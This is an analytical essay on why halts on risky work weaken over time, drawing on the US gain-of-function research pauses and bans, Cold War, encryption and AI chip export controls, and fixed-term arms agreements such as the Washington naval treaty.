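An agency head could exempt a project by finding it "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security. NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. Two months after the announcement, it had exempted seven of them (five on MERS and two on flu) and refused no requests, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014).

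The Congressional Research Service also counts 18 projects and seven exemptions. But TheBlaze (2017), relaying the New York Times, reported 21 halted projects and ten exemptions, five for flu and five for MERS. The three extra exemptions are all for flu, and both counts leave eleven projects halted. The counts may differ because they come from different dates. NIH had warned in November 2014 that its list could change as it discussed the details with researchers.

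At least seven of the ten exemptions came in the first two months of the 38-month pause. If exemptions had relieved pressure that built up over time, most should have come later. Those seven came together, the day after scientists defended their work at a public meeting on the pause.

The MERS exemptions mostly corrected a rule that was too broad. The virus does not make ordinary mice ill, so researchers were adapting it to mice in order to test vaccines and drugs. The pause covered any mammal, so it included this work. Ralph Baric, a virologist at the University of North Carolina, told WFDD that he probably was making the virus more dangerous "if you're a mouse". KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reported that Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, thought it reasonable to end the pause for coronaviruses altogether, because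 nobody was trying to make them more contagious in people. Unlike the permits for scientific whaling, these exemptions did not allow the main forbidden activity to continue.

But Inglesby argued that the work was fairly safe, whereas the exemption was for urgent work. Officials had used an emergency clause to make up for a flawed definition. That did little harm here, but they could use the same clause for a project that was urgent and dangerous, or one that was neither urgent nor safe.

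The work that had started the controversy did stop. Ron Fouchier, whose Dutch laboratory had done some of the ferret experiments with American money, received stop-work orders in October 2014 and did not apply for a waiver. When the pause ended, he told WNYC that his NIH-funded research had been on hold for several years (*NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse*).

### Who decides what the words cover

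An experiment outside the definition needs no exemption, so no count of exemptions includes it. The best-documented example comes from emails that the campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained by suing NIH and described in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*.

In May 2016 EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit with an NIH grant, reported that its partners at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had built hybrid viruses from SARS-related bat coronaviruses. They had done so in September 2015 without telling NIH first. EcoHealth proposed to test these viruses and build others, and NIH staff asked whether the pause applied.

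EcoHealth's director, Peter Daszak, replied that the hybrids were SARS-like viruses rather than SARS, and that earlier research suggested they would not be more harmful. A member of NIH's informal review committee agreed that they were "technically not covered by the pause", and several colleagues said they had no concerns. NIH allowed the work in July, on the condition that the researchers stop and report if the viruses grew much better than expected.

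In mice with some human genes, one hybrid later proved far more infectious than the original virus. In 2024 the health department suspended EcoHealth's grant, partly because EcoHealth had not immediately stopped the experiment and reported the result. These viruses were too genetically different from the virus that causes COVID-19 to have given rise to it, and nobody has proved where that virus came from.

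NIH has maintained that the project did not meet the pause's criteria. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has long opposed such research, says that officials approved it "in clear violation of the Pause". The pause's wording could support either position, because it covered "SARS viruses" without specifying how closely related a virus had to be, and it depended on what results someone could reasonably anticipate.

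A rule based on expected results gives a lot of influence to the person proposing the experiment, because that person usually knows the most about it. Daszak cited a study in which a similar hybrid was weaker than SARS. He also cited a newer paper from the same laboratory, but did not mention its conclusion that this group of viruses could infect people directly. The committee largely relied on his assurances.

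This decision came twenty months into the pause, much later than the first exemptions, but the question arose because EcoHealth had reported new work, so the timing does not show that officials were becoming more lenient. Telling whether the definition loosened over time would require the committee's decisions on similar projects from 2014 to 2017. The emails do show that an informal exchange among colleagues could settle what the halt covered, which was probably just as true in the first month.

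### "Until a policy is adopted"

The funding pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. Officials expected expert advice to take six months and writing the policy to take three. But NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) shows that the expert board was still completing its report on 24 May 2016. The White House published guidance for agencies in January 2017, and the health department took another eleven months to turn it into a review system. NIH lifted the pause on the day the department finished, 19 December 2017.

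The condition made the pause last much longer than planned. A fixed one-year term would have expired in October 2015, seven months before the board met to finish its advice, and officials would have had to renew the pause or let the work resume without new rules. Without a fixed term, they could take longer. The delay mainly burdened a few laboratories, some of which had been able to redirect their funding.

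The condition at least specified something the government could do. If it had required settling the scientific dispute first, the pause might have lasted much longer. Fouchier predicted in 2014 that comparing risks and benefits numerically would be "close to impossible", and that the result would still be a judgement call.

Scientists complained from the first week that the pause was stopping important public health research (Greenfieldboyce (2014), *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding*). When the pause ended, Samuel Stanley, who chaired the expert board, said he feared it had delayed vital research, though he thought closer scrutiny could also improve laboratories' safety culture (Labroots (2017)). He was speaking for himself, not the board.

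For some projects, the halt continued after the pause formally ended. Officials had yet to decide on a handful of flu and MERS studies, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*. The two flu projects that had redirected their money went to the new review panel in 2018, and NIH released funds for the halted work only in 2019, more than four years after stopping it.

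### Four projects reviewed

The pause covered three kinds of virus, while the system that replaced it could apply to any pathogen. The new system was narrower in another way, because the health department's panel reviewed a proposal only if scientists expected it to involve an enhanced version of a pathogen that was likely to be both highly virulent and able to spread widely and uncontrollably among people.

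The panel had reviewed four projects by 2024. It approved the two flu projects with changes that reduced their risks or increased their benefits, and it rejected the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two. Britschgi (2025) wrote in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel approved almost everything without changes, but ASPR's record contradicts this.

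Critics had a better argument about the projects the panel never saw. NIH decided which proposals to refer, so the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether it needed outside review. The Wuhan experiments continued for at least three years after the pause and never reached the panel. Four referrals in about seven years could mean very little research met the definition, or that NIH staff seldom recognised it. Without an independent count of the proposals that qualified, nobody can say how many the panel missed.

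In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy. It would have covered work that made dangerous pathogens more transmissible, more virulent or better at escaping existing immunity. But funding agencies would still have chosen which projects went to higher review. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it.

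### A suspension with no exceptions

Trump's order defined *dangerous gain-of-function research* as work that could cause "significant societal consequences" and have at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would end support for such work in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, suspend support elsewhere, and accept no requests for exceptions.

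NIH suspended 40 projects in July 2025. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 affected awards for work on the disease. In a letter, an NIH official flagged another 172 awards on various subjects for possible suspension. Britschgi found that even opponents of gain-of-function research criticised the list, because it included low-risk bacterial and fungal projects but almost no work on viruses.

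Ebright accused NIH's virology staff of nullifying the order by not reporting the projects they oversaw, and said dozens of studies on SARS, MERS and bird flu should have been on the list. His claim about their motives is an opponent's inference, and staff may have interpreted a vague definition differently. If he is right about the omissions, the suspension was weak within three months of the order even though it allowed no exceptions. Officials still had to decide which projects fitted the definition, and leaving a project off the list had the same effect as exempting it.

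The order gave the White House 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to write permanent rules. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. The 2014 pause had also run for more than three times its planned length. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers who reviewed drafts for NIH before it let him go, saw no practical reason for missing the deadline. He said the internal arguments were about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

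### The ban of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers work on any biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of the seven outcomes and the result could seriously harm society. It includes recreating extinct pathogens and making "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. It does not cover purely computational research unless foreign entities of concern take part.

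Borderline projects go to a single independent body. If that body finds that a project does not meet the definition, the funding agency may fund it. This takes the final assessment away from the agency's staff, as critics of the Wuhan decision had wanted. But researchers still make the first assessment, and their university certifies it.

The penalties are also heavier than in 2014, when a laboratory mainly risked losing the money for the halted project. An institution that breaks the 2026 rules can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life-science money. The review body may also audit up to 25% of researchers' declarations that their work is not covered. A researcher who made one false declaration would face at most a 25% chance of a random audit, and one who made three would face at most a 58% chance of at least one. The auditors would still have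 to recognise that the declaration was false.

| Halt | Planned length | Actual length | Whom it bound | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' stop on H5N1 work, 2012–13 | 60 days | About a year | Those who agreed to it | No formal system |
| Funding pause, 2014–17 | Under a year | 3 years 2 months | Recipients of federal money | Seven to ten projects |
| Suspension under the 2025 order | 120 days, until new rules | 18 months by November 2026, and continuing | Recipients of federal money | NIH accepts no requests |
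| Funding ban, from July 2026 | No end date; review at least every four years | In force, awaiting guidance | Recipients of federal money | Faster review in emergencies |

The new policy did not immediately end the 2025 suspension. NIH will lift it once agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body, so projects that turn out to be permissible are again waiting on officials. The guidance was due on 17 November 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still described the flagged projects as paused.

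Scientists disagree about whether the ban is too broad or too narrow, and some think it could prove to be either. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) warns that it will make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The ban's breadth depends largely on what officials count as a substantial risk.

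### Work that someone else pays for

A funding halt can apply to work abroad, as Fouchier's stop-work orders showed, but only to work the funder pays for. NIH's grant sent about $160,000 a year to the Wuhan institute. Losing that sum might end a project but would hardly stop a major national laboratory from doing similar work with its own government's support. There appears to be no public count of how many halted experiments moved to private or foreign funders, so more of the work covered by the 2014 pause could have continued than the American records suggest.

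The 2026 policy uses federal money to gain some influence over privately funded work. A university that takes federal life-science money must look for dangerous gain-of-function research on its premises, whoever pays for it, and report it every year. Institutions without federal funding are only encouraged to follow similar procedures, though not doing so may count against them if they later apply for it. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would require a new law.

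Scientists had asked Congress in 2024 to extend that year's policy to such research regardless of who funded it, though they called the policy the clearest set of rules in the world for this work, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. A bill introduced in both houses in 2025 would create an independent board that could block risky projects, but only those seeking federal money. The halt researchers adopted in 2012 is still the only one of these halts that applied regardless of funding source, and it bound only those who chose to join.

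## How soon do others catch up? Export controls

The funding halts on virus research did not apply to scientists with other sponsors. Export controls are useful evidence on how quickly such outsiders catch up. A government that forbids its companies to sell a technology to a rival is trying to halt the rival's progress. The control weakens as the rival learns to make the technology or smuggles it in, or as the government relents.

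The comparison with other halts is imperfect because a country that imposes an export control keeps developing the technology itself, so its rival has to catch up with a leader that is still making progress.

### When a control loses its point

Export lawyers use the term *foreign availability* for the point at which a control stops being useful because others sell the same thing. Under American rules dating from the Cold War, it exists when the target country can in fact get an item of comparable quality from a non-American source, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. These conditions can be met years apart, since a rival may build one good chip long before it can build a million.

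The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, still applies a version of this idea to chipmaking tools and supercomputers. Under a clause reprinted in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case if an uncontrolled foreign item "performs the same function". The clause does not mention quantity, so a seller could meet it sooner than the older test.

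### The Soviet embargo, encryption and satellites

In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up a committee, CoCom, to coordinate an embargo on exports of militarily useful goods to the Soviet bloc. It eventually had seventeen members. Any member could veto an exception, but no treaty bound them, and each government had to enforce the embargo lists at home.

The members cut the lists sharply in 1954 and again in 1958, largely because Western Europe wanted the trade. During the Korean War they had adopted a tougher list for China. Britain abandoned it on its own in 1957, and most of the others soon followed. Later revisions released older computers and machine tools as better ones appeared. A shorter list doesn't necessarily mean weaker controls, because a control on the best technology has to drop older products or officials will spend their time policing goods that anyone can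 buy.

The embargo's most famous leak came in its fourth decade. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan supplied a shipyard in Leningrad with milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg provided the computer controls. The export paperwork described simpler machines, and CoCom learned of the sale only when an employee of the trading company involved wrote to it in late 1985. American officials said the sale had badly damaged the West's ability to track Soviet submarines, but the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so it is hard to say how much difference the sale made.

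CoCom closed in March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union dissolved, and a looser arrangement without a veto replaced it. The embargo had lasted 44 years and ended because its target had disappeared. By most accounts the Soviet Union was further behind in computing in the 1980s than in the 1960s, although central planning probably held it back as much as the embargo did.

American controls on encryption lost their purpose much faster. In the 1990s, companies could freely export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were short, typically 40 bits, which gives about a trillion possible keys. By 1997 a graduate student with a network of ordinary workstations could find such a key in three and a half hours. The exportable products therefore gave little protection, and foreign buyers had good reason to buy elsewhere. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington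 University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

Encryption software also spread abroad easily. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and scanned it back into computers abroad. In January 2000 the United States let companies sell most mass-market encryption overseas after a single review.

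Satellites are a more disputed case. In March 1999 Congress had commercial satellites moved to the arms-export list, after American companies helped China investigate a failed launch. European manufacturers began building satellites without American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one in 2005. According to a widely quoted comparison, the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. But the comparison starts four years before the rule changed, and demand for satellites slumped during the decade it covers, when the telecoms boom ended. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the ordinary export list but kept the ban on selling them to China.

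These cases differ mostly in how hard the substitute was to make. Strong encryption needed only good programmers, while satellites needed an aerospace industry, which Europe already had. The Soviet Union had no outside supplier of advanced chips and never built a competitive industry of its own.

### American controls on AI chips

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences to export the most powerful chips, and the tools that make them, to China. The rules have changed direction several times since.

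| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools sold to China | Tighter |
| From November 2022 | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800, redesigned to fit the limits | Redesign |
| October 2023 | New limits catch the redesigned chips | Tighter |
| 2024 | Nvidia sells the H20, designed for the new limits | Redesign |
| December 2024 | Wider controls, including on high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
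| January 2025 | "Diffusion rule" extends licensing to most of the world | Tighter |
| April 2025 | H20 sales halted | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Government declines to enforce the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Government reverses the H20 halt | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Rules on remote access and on five higher-risk countries | Tighter |

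The first limit applied only to chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly, so Nvidia escaped it by slowing the connection and leaving the processor unchanged. The revision a year later changed the measurements to prevent this, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. It also made sellers notify the government about some chips just below the new limits, and required licences for sales to certain buyers anywhere in the world.

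Nvidia responded to the export controls with the H20 chip. China had imported nearly $18 billion worth of H20s when the Trump administration stopped the sales in April 2025. The administration reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

The administration also abandoned the diffusion rule, the most ambitious of the controls, before companies had to comply. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule set worldwide licensing requirements, with compliance generally due from 15 May 2025. The older licensing requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies survived. In guidance a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters they still needed licences to supply such companies, even outside China.

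The largest relaxation came in December 2025, after an October summit between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20.

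The rule that put this into effect capped shipments of a chip to China at half of what the seller had shipped to American customers, required an independent laboratory to test samples, and required the buyer to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. At the time, Congress was considering restrictions on renting chips to China through the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the rule and the proposed restrictions sent mixed signals about what the United States wanted.

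In July a Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Yet Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. China was now more reluctant than the United States. In August it let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, under its own import licences. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

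The policy shifted again in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over ties to a businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November the government issued rules that require overseas data centres to identify their users if they serve companies from China and several other countries. The rules also add licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the third quarter (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

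Huang was back as chief executive within two weeks, with Trump's public support, but Congress was still moving towards tighter chip controls. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of tougher chip bills for the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The bills would bar sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least eighteen months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

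The rules tightened for two and a half years, mostly loosened for nine months under a new president, and tightened again after an election defeat and a scandal. Relaxations did not become more common each year, as they should have if the controls were weakening with age. The record seems to fit better with the view that events decide what happens to a halt. However, it covers only four years, and the relaxation of January 2026 was large.

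### Chips that reached China anyway

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same amount. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips worth 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power. The newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, which is within that range.

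The flow of smuggled chips grew quickly, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, but their total computing power tripled because smugglers switched to newer, more powerful models. Part of the growth came from the halt on H20 sales, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to the black market. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved over $1 billion of chips during the three-month halt. Demand for black-market chips then seemed to drop when the United States lifted the halt, so smuggling did not simply increase the longer the controls lasted.

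Chinese companies could also rent banned chips in other countries, because the controls applied to physical exports. A Chinese laboratory could use all of a chip's capacity in a Malaysian data centre without the chip ever going to China. This gap stayed open for four years. According to Institute for Progress forecasts in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling. The new rules are meant to reduce both.

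ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including rented chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that all the leading Chinese models show signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer as saying the training may have happened outside China.

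Enforcement was slow even when officials had a suspect. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026 the treasury secretary complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict exports to the company. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. In the incentive model, a penalty doesn't deter anyone if the government would rather not impose it. Huang was asked about smuggling at the Senate hearing in December and said that "regretfully" he believed it was happening, but he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

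### How much China can make

China has already replaced American chips, measured by market share. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* quotes Huang as admitting that Nvidia had "dropped to zero" in China. Analysts expect Chinese companies to supply 90% of the home market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But market share is a poor guide to whether the controls still work, and output is a better one, because a company can have most of a market that is badly short of chips.

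| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's (Council on Foreign Relations) | 5% | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's (Epoch AI) | – | Under 4% | About 1% through 2028 with Chinese-made memory alone |
| Chinese output as a share of American (Institute for Progress) | 1–4% | 1–2% | – |

All three rows compare computing power rather than numbers of chips. The first comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which deliberately makes generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. Epoch AI finds that the main limit for now is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. It expects the shortage to ease as Chinese production grows through 2030.

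Some of China's early AI chip output depended on evading export controls. Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and was on course for 805,000 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. But it had got around the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million of the processors inside those chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

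Chinese factories have since taken over more of the work. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts advanced capacity at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, at 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC still takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC takes around three for similar technology.

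Chinese chips also lag in quality. Huawei does not plan to match Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027, more than three years after Nvidia began shipping it. Because Chinese suppliers fall short on both quality and quantity, foreign availability does not yet exist for AI chips by the Cold War definition.

### Do controls expire or compound?

Critics of the export controls think they help China catch up sooner, because a Chinese company that cannot rely on Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can spend the income on better chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years against giving up the Chinese market. Earlier American export controls on encryption and satellites gave foreign competitors customers who might otherwise have bought American products.

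The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* replies that American chip sales would do little to slow China's drive to make its own. Chinese factories cannot meet domestic demand, so imported chips would add to China's supply instead of displacing Huawei's. China's behaviour supports this, since it restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed them again and later refused most H200 deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributes the refusals to an effort to build demand for Chinese chips.

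Despite those refusals, the controls may have sped up substitution. China may be so determined to stop relying on Nvidia because the United States has shown that it can cut off supply overnight. If so, selling more chips now would not undo the effect.

The opposing view is that the controls' effect grows over time, because the frontier keeps moving. In the Council on Foreign Relations' scenario, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, yet its computing power falls from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's. That would require Nvidia's output of computing power to grow about twelvefold, even if Huawei's chips got no better. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy in which the United States holds back China's supply while building up its own as fast as it can.

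Whether the gap closes depends on relative growth. If a rival makes a share s of the leader's output, and its yearly growth factor is r times the leader's, it draws level after

ln(1 / s) / ln(r) years.

Suppose the leader's output doubles every year and the rival starts at 4% of the leader's output. If the rival's output triples every year, it grows by a factor of 1.5 a year relative to the leader's (r = 1.5), and the rival catches up in about eight years. If the rival's output quadruples every year, catching up takes 4.6 years. If it only doubles, the rival never catches up, however long the control lasts.

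The compounding argument is strongest for relative power and weaker for any fixed amount. A rival that needs a certain number of chips for some purpose will eventually have them, even if its share keeps falling. A control fixed at the level of the H200 could become pointless around 2028, while one that moved with Nvidia's best chip might last as long as Huawei stayed three years behind. Encryption controls set a fixed level, and ordinary computers overtook it. A halt in which the leaders stopped would also fix the level that outsiders had to reach.

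In practice, China is also less far behind than the hardware gap suggests. Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, but Parrack estimates the overall American lead in computing power at only about nine to one, and Chinese models trail American ones by months. China has filled much of the difference with foreign chips it bought, rented or smuggled.

### What time does to each cause of decay

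Substitution abroad depends most on time, because factories take years to build and engineers take years to learn how to run them. It is also fairly predictable, since companies publish product plans and analysts can count the machines they buy. But the age of a control alone doesn't show how far substitution has gone. Europe took about six years to launch a satellite free of American parts on a Chinese rocket, while the Soviet Union failed to catch up in computing after 44 years. The chip controls restrict chipmaking tools as well as chips, which should slow substitution, but only while other suppliers cooperate. The most important is the Dutch company ASML, which makes almost all of the most advanced lithography machines. Bills before the Senate would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions.

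Leakage depends more on prices and policing than on how long the controls have been in place. It grows when a new rule cuts off legal supply or a better chip comes out, and it can shrink when legal sales resume or the police break up a large smuggling network. Smugglers and investigators both get better with practice. Time matters most when a gap in the rules stays open, as with rented chips, because companies build businesses around it.

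The timing of domestic lobbying follows the political calendar, but the revenue at stake has grown. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, several times what it earned in total from the H20 in China. In the incentive model, the gain from ending the halt has risen because the forbidden product has become more valuable. Substitution reduces that gain in the long run, since sellers have less to lobby for once the customer has another supplier.

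The targeted country can also retaliate to get the controls eased. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment, and in December 2024 it banned sales to the United States in response to wider chip controls. Chinese limits on mineral exports helped force the United States to back down in the trade war of 2025. China suspended the gallium ban in November 2025 as part of a truce and extended the suspension in November 2026, eight days after the new chip rules. A researcher at China's Commerce Ministry said the country was being patient but still had "many options".

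## Do end dates and renewals help? Halts with a fixed term

China suspended its gallium ban for a year and later extended the suspension, so both governments had a set date for reconsidering it. Many halts also have end dates. An end date makes governments more willing to join, because they will often accept a restriction for five years that they would refuse to accept permanently. It also means someone has to check whether the halt is still needed. But because the parties know when the halt ends, they can spend its last years preparing to resume, and one that expects its rivals to resume on the final day may decide to resume early.

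### How a known last day can undo a halt

Suppose two governments agree to halt a kind of work for three years, and each decides every year whether to comply. If both comply, each gains 3 that year. If one resumes alone, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both resume, each gains 1.

In the third and final year there is no future cooperation left to protect, so each government does better by resuming development, whatever the other does. Both can foresee this in the second year. Complying that year won't make the other government comply in the third, so both resume in the second year too, and by the same reasoning in the first. Each government ends up with 3 over the three years when it could have had 9. Game theorists call this *backward unravelling*, and in principle it would also completely undo a thirty-year halt.

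The argument requires both governments to be certain that the third year is the last. Suppose instead that the halt comes up for renewal at the end of each term, and that a breach ends it for good. Compared with a world in which both have resumed, each year of the halt is worth an extra 2 to each government, and a breach is worth an extra 4, once. If a term lasts n years and the chance of renewal is q, complying in the last year of a term pays when

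q > 1 / (n + 1).

A one-year halt therefore needs more than a 50% chance of renewal, a three-year halt more than 25%, and a ten-year halt more than about 9%, because renewing a longer term is worth more.

Real halts can avoid unravelling in other ways too. A government may comply for a while because it thinks its rival would keep its word to the end if treated well. In experiments with a known number of rounds, players often cooperate at first and defect near the end. The parties may also be able to punish a breach in the final year through dealings that outlast the halt, such as trade or an alliance.

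### Why states choose limited terms

Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that an end date can make a promise more believable. States often cannot foresee who will gain from an agreement. If the term is unlimited, a later shock may make one party lose so badly that it breaks its word. A short term limits that loss and lets the parties renegotiate once they know more. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, likewise argue that states reopen investment treaties when they learn more about their consequences.

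Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders judged what problems each agreement faced, and a separate group recorded its terms. About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty about how the gains would turn out, and end dates were more common among these. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book on the project, reports that most agreements in the sample have an end date, including just over half of the environmental ones and more than 80% of the economic ones.

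The 1962 International Coffee Agreement shows how a limited term can settle a dispute. It gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers expected to export more. Both sides could accept a temporary division, and by 1983 later agreements had cut Brazil's share from 39.2% to 30.8%. These agreements formed one continuous arrangement, so counting each expiry as a failure would overstate how often it failed.

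Koremenos also treats the end of the coffee agreements as a success, because they had solved the problem they were created to solve. That is generous, given that the members suspended the quotas in July 1989 after failing to agree on new ones, and coffee prices fell steeply.

Permanent agreements also take longer to negotiate, since each side has more to lose from poor terms. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that bargaining over them lasted twice as long as bargaining over agreements with an end date. These findings help explain why states choose end dates, but they do not show that states keep fixed-term promises better than permanent ones. Most of the agreements in Koremenos's sample are also not halts.

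### The battleship holiday, 1921 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building expensive battleships. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy that stopped most of this work. It also barred the parties from starting new battleships for ten years from 12 November 1921 (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). As exceptions, Britain could build two, and France and Italy could start some replacements from 1927.

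The navies shifted to building ships that the treaty restricted less or not at all. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains that the treaty limited the size of cruisers, destroyers and submarines but not their number. A cruiser could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, and navies soon adopted that maximum as a standard design. The treaty's definition of an aircraft carrier excluded ships under 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a smaller carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to avoid the limits.

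In April 1930, nineteen months before the holiday was due to end, the parties met in London and extended it to the end of 1936. They also brought small carriers under the rules, according to NavWeaps' text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not. The first deadline therefore strengthened the halt by giving negotiators an occasion to correct the definitions.

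However, the extension built up demand for new ships. Under the Washington treaty, a battleship was due for replacement after twenty years, and the London treaty let navies keep any replacement rights they had deferred. By the mid-1930s, all but two ships in Britain's battle fleet dated from the First World War or had been designed during it, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *HMS King George V (1939); Warship; Battleship*. Pressure on this halt did grow over time, as anyone could have predicted from the dates when the ships entered service.

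Japan's leaders wanted a navy as large as the American and British ones. The Washington treaty's other limits would continue after 1936 unless a party gave two years' notice, and notice from one party would end the treaty for all. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the close of 1936. Time magazine reported that the world had long expected it.

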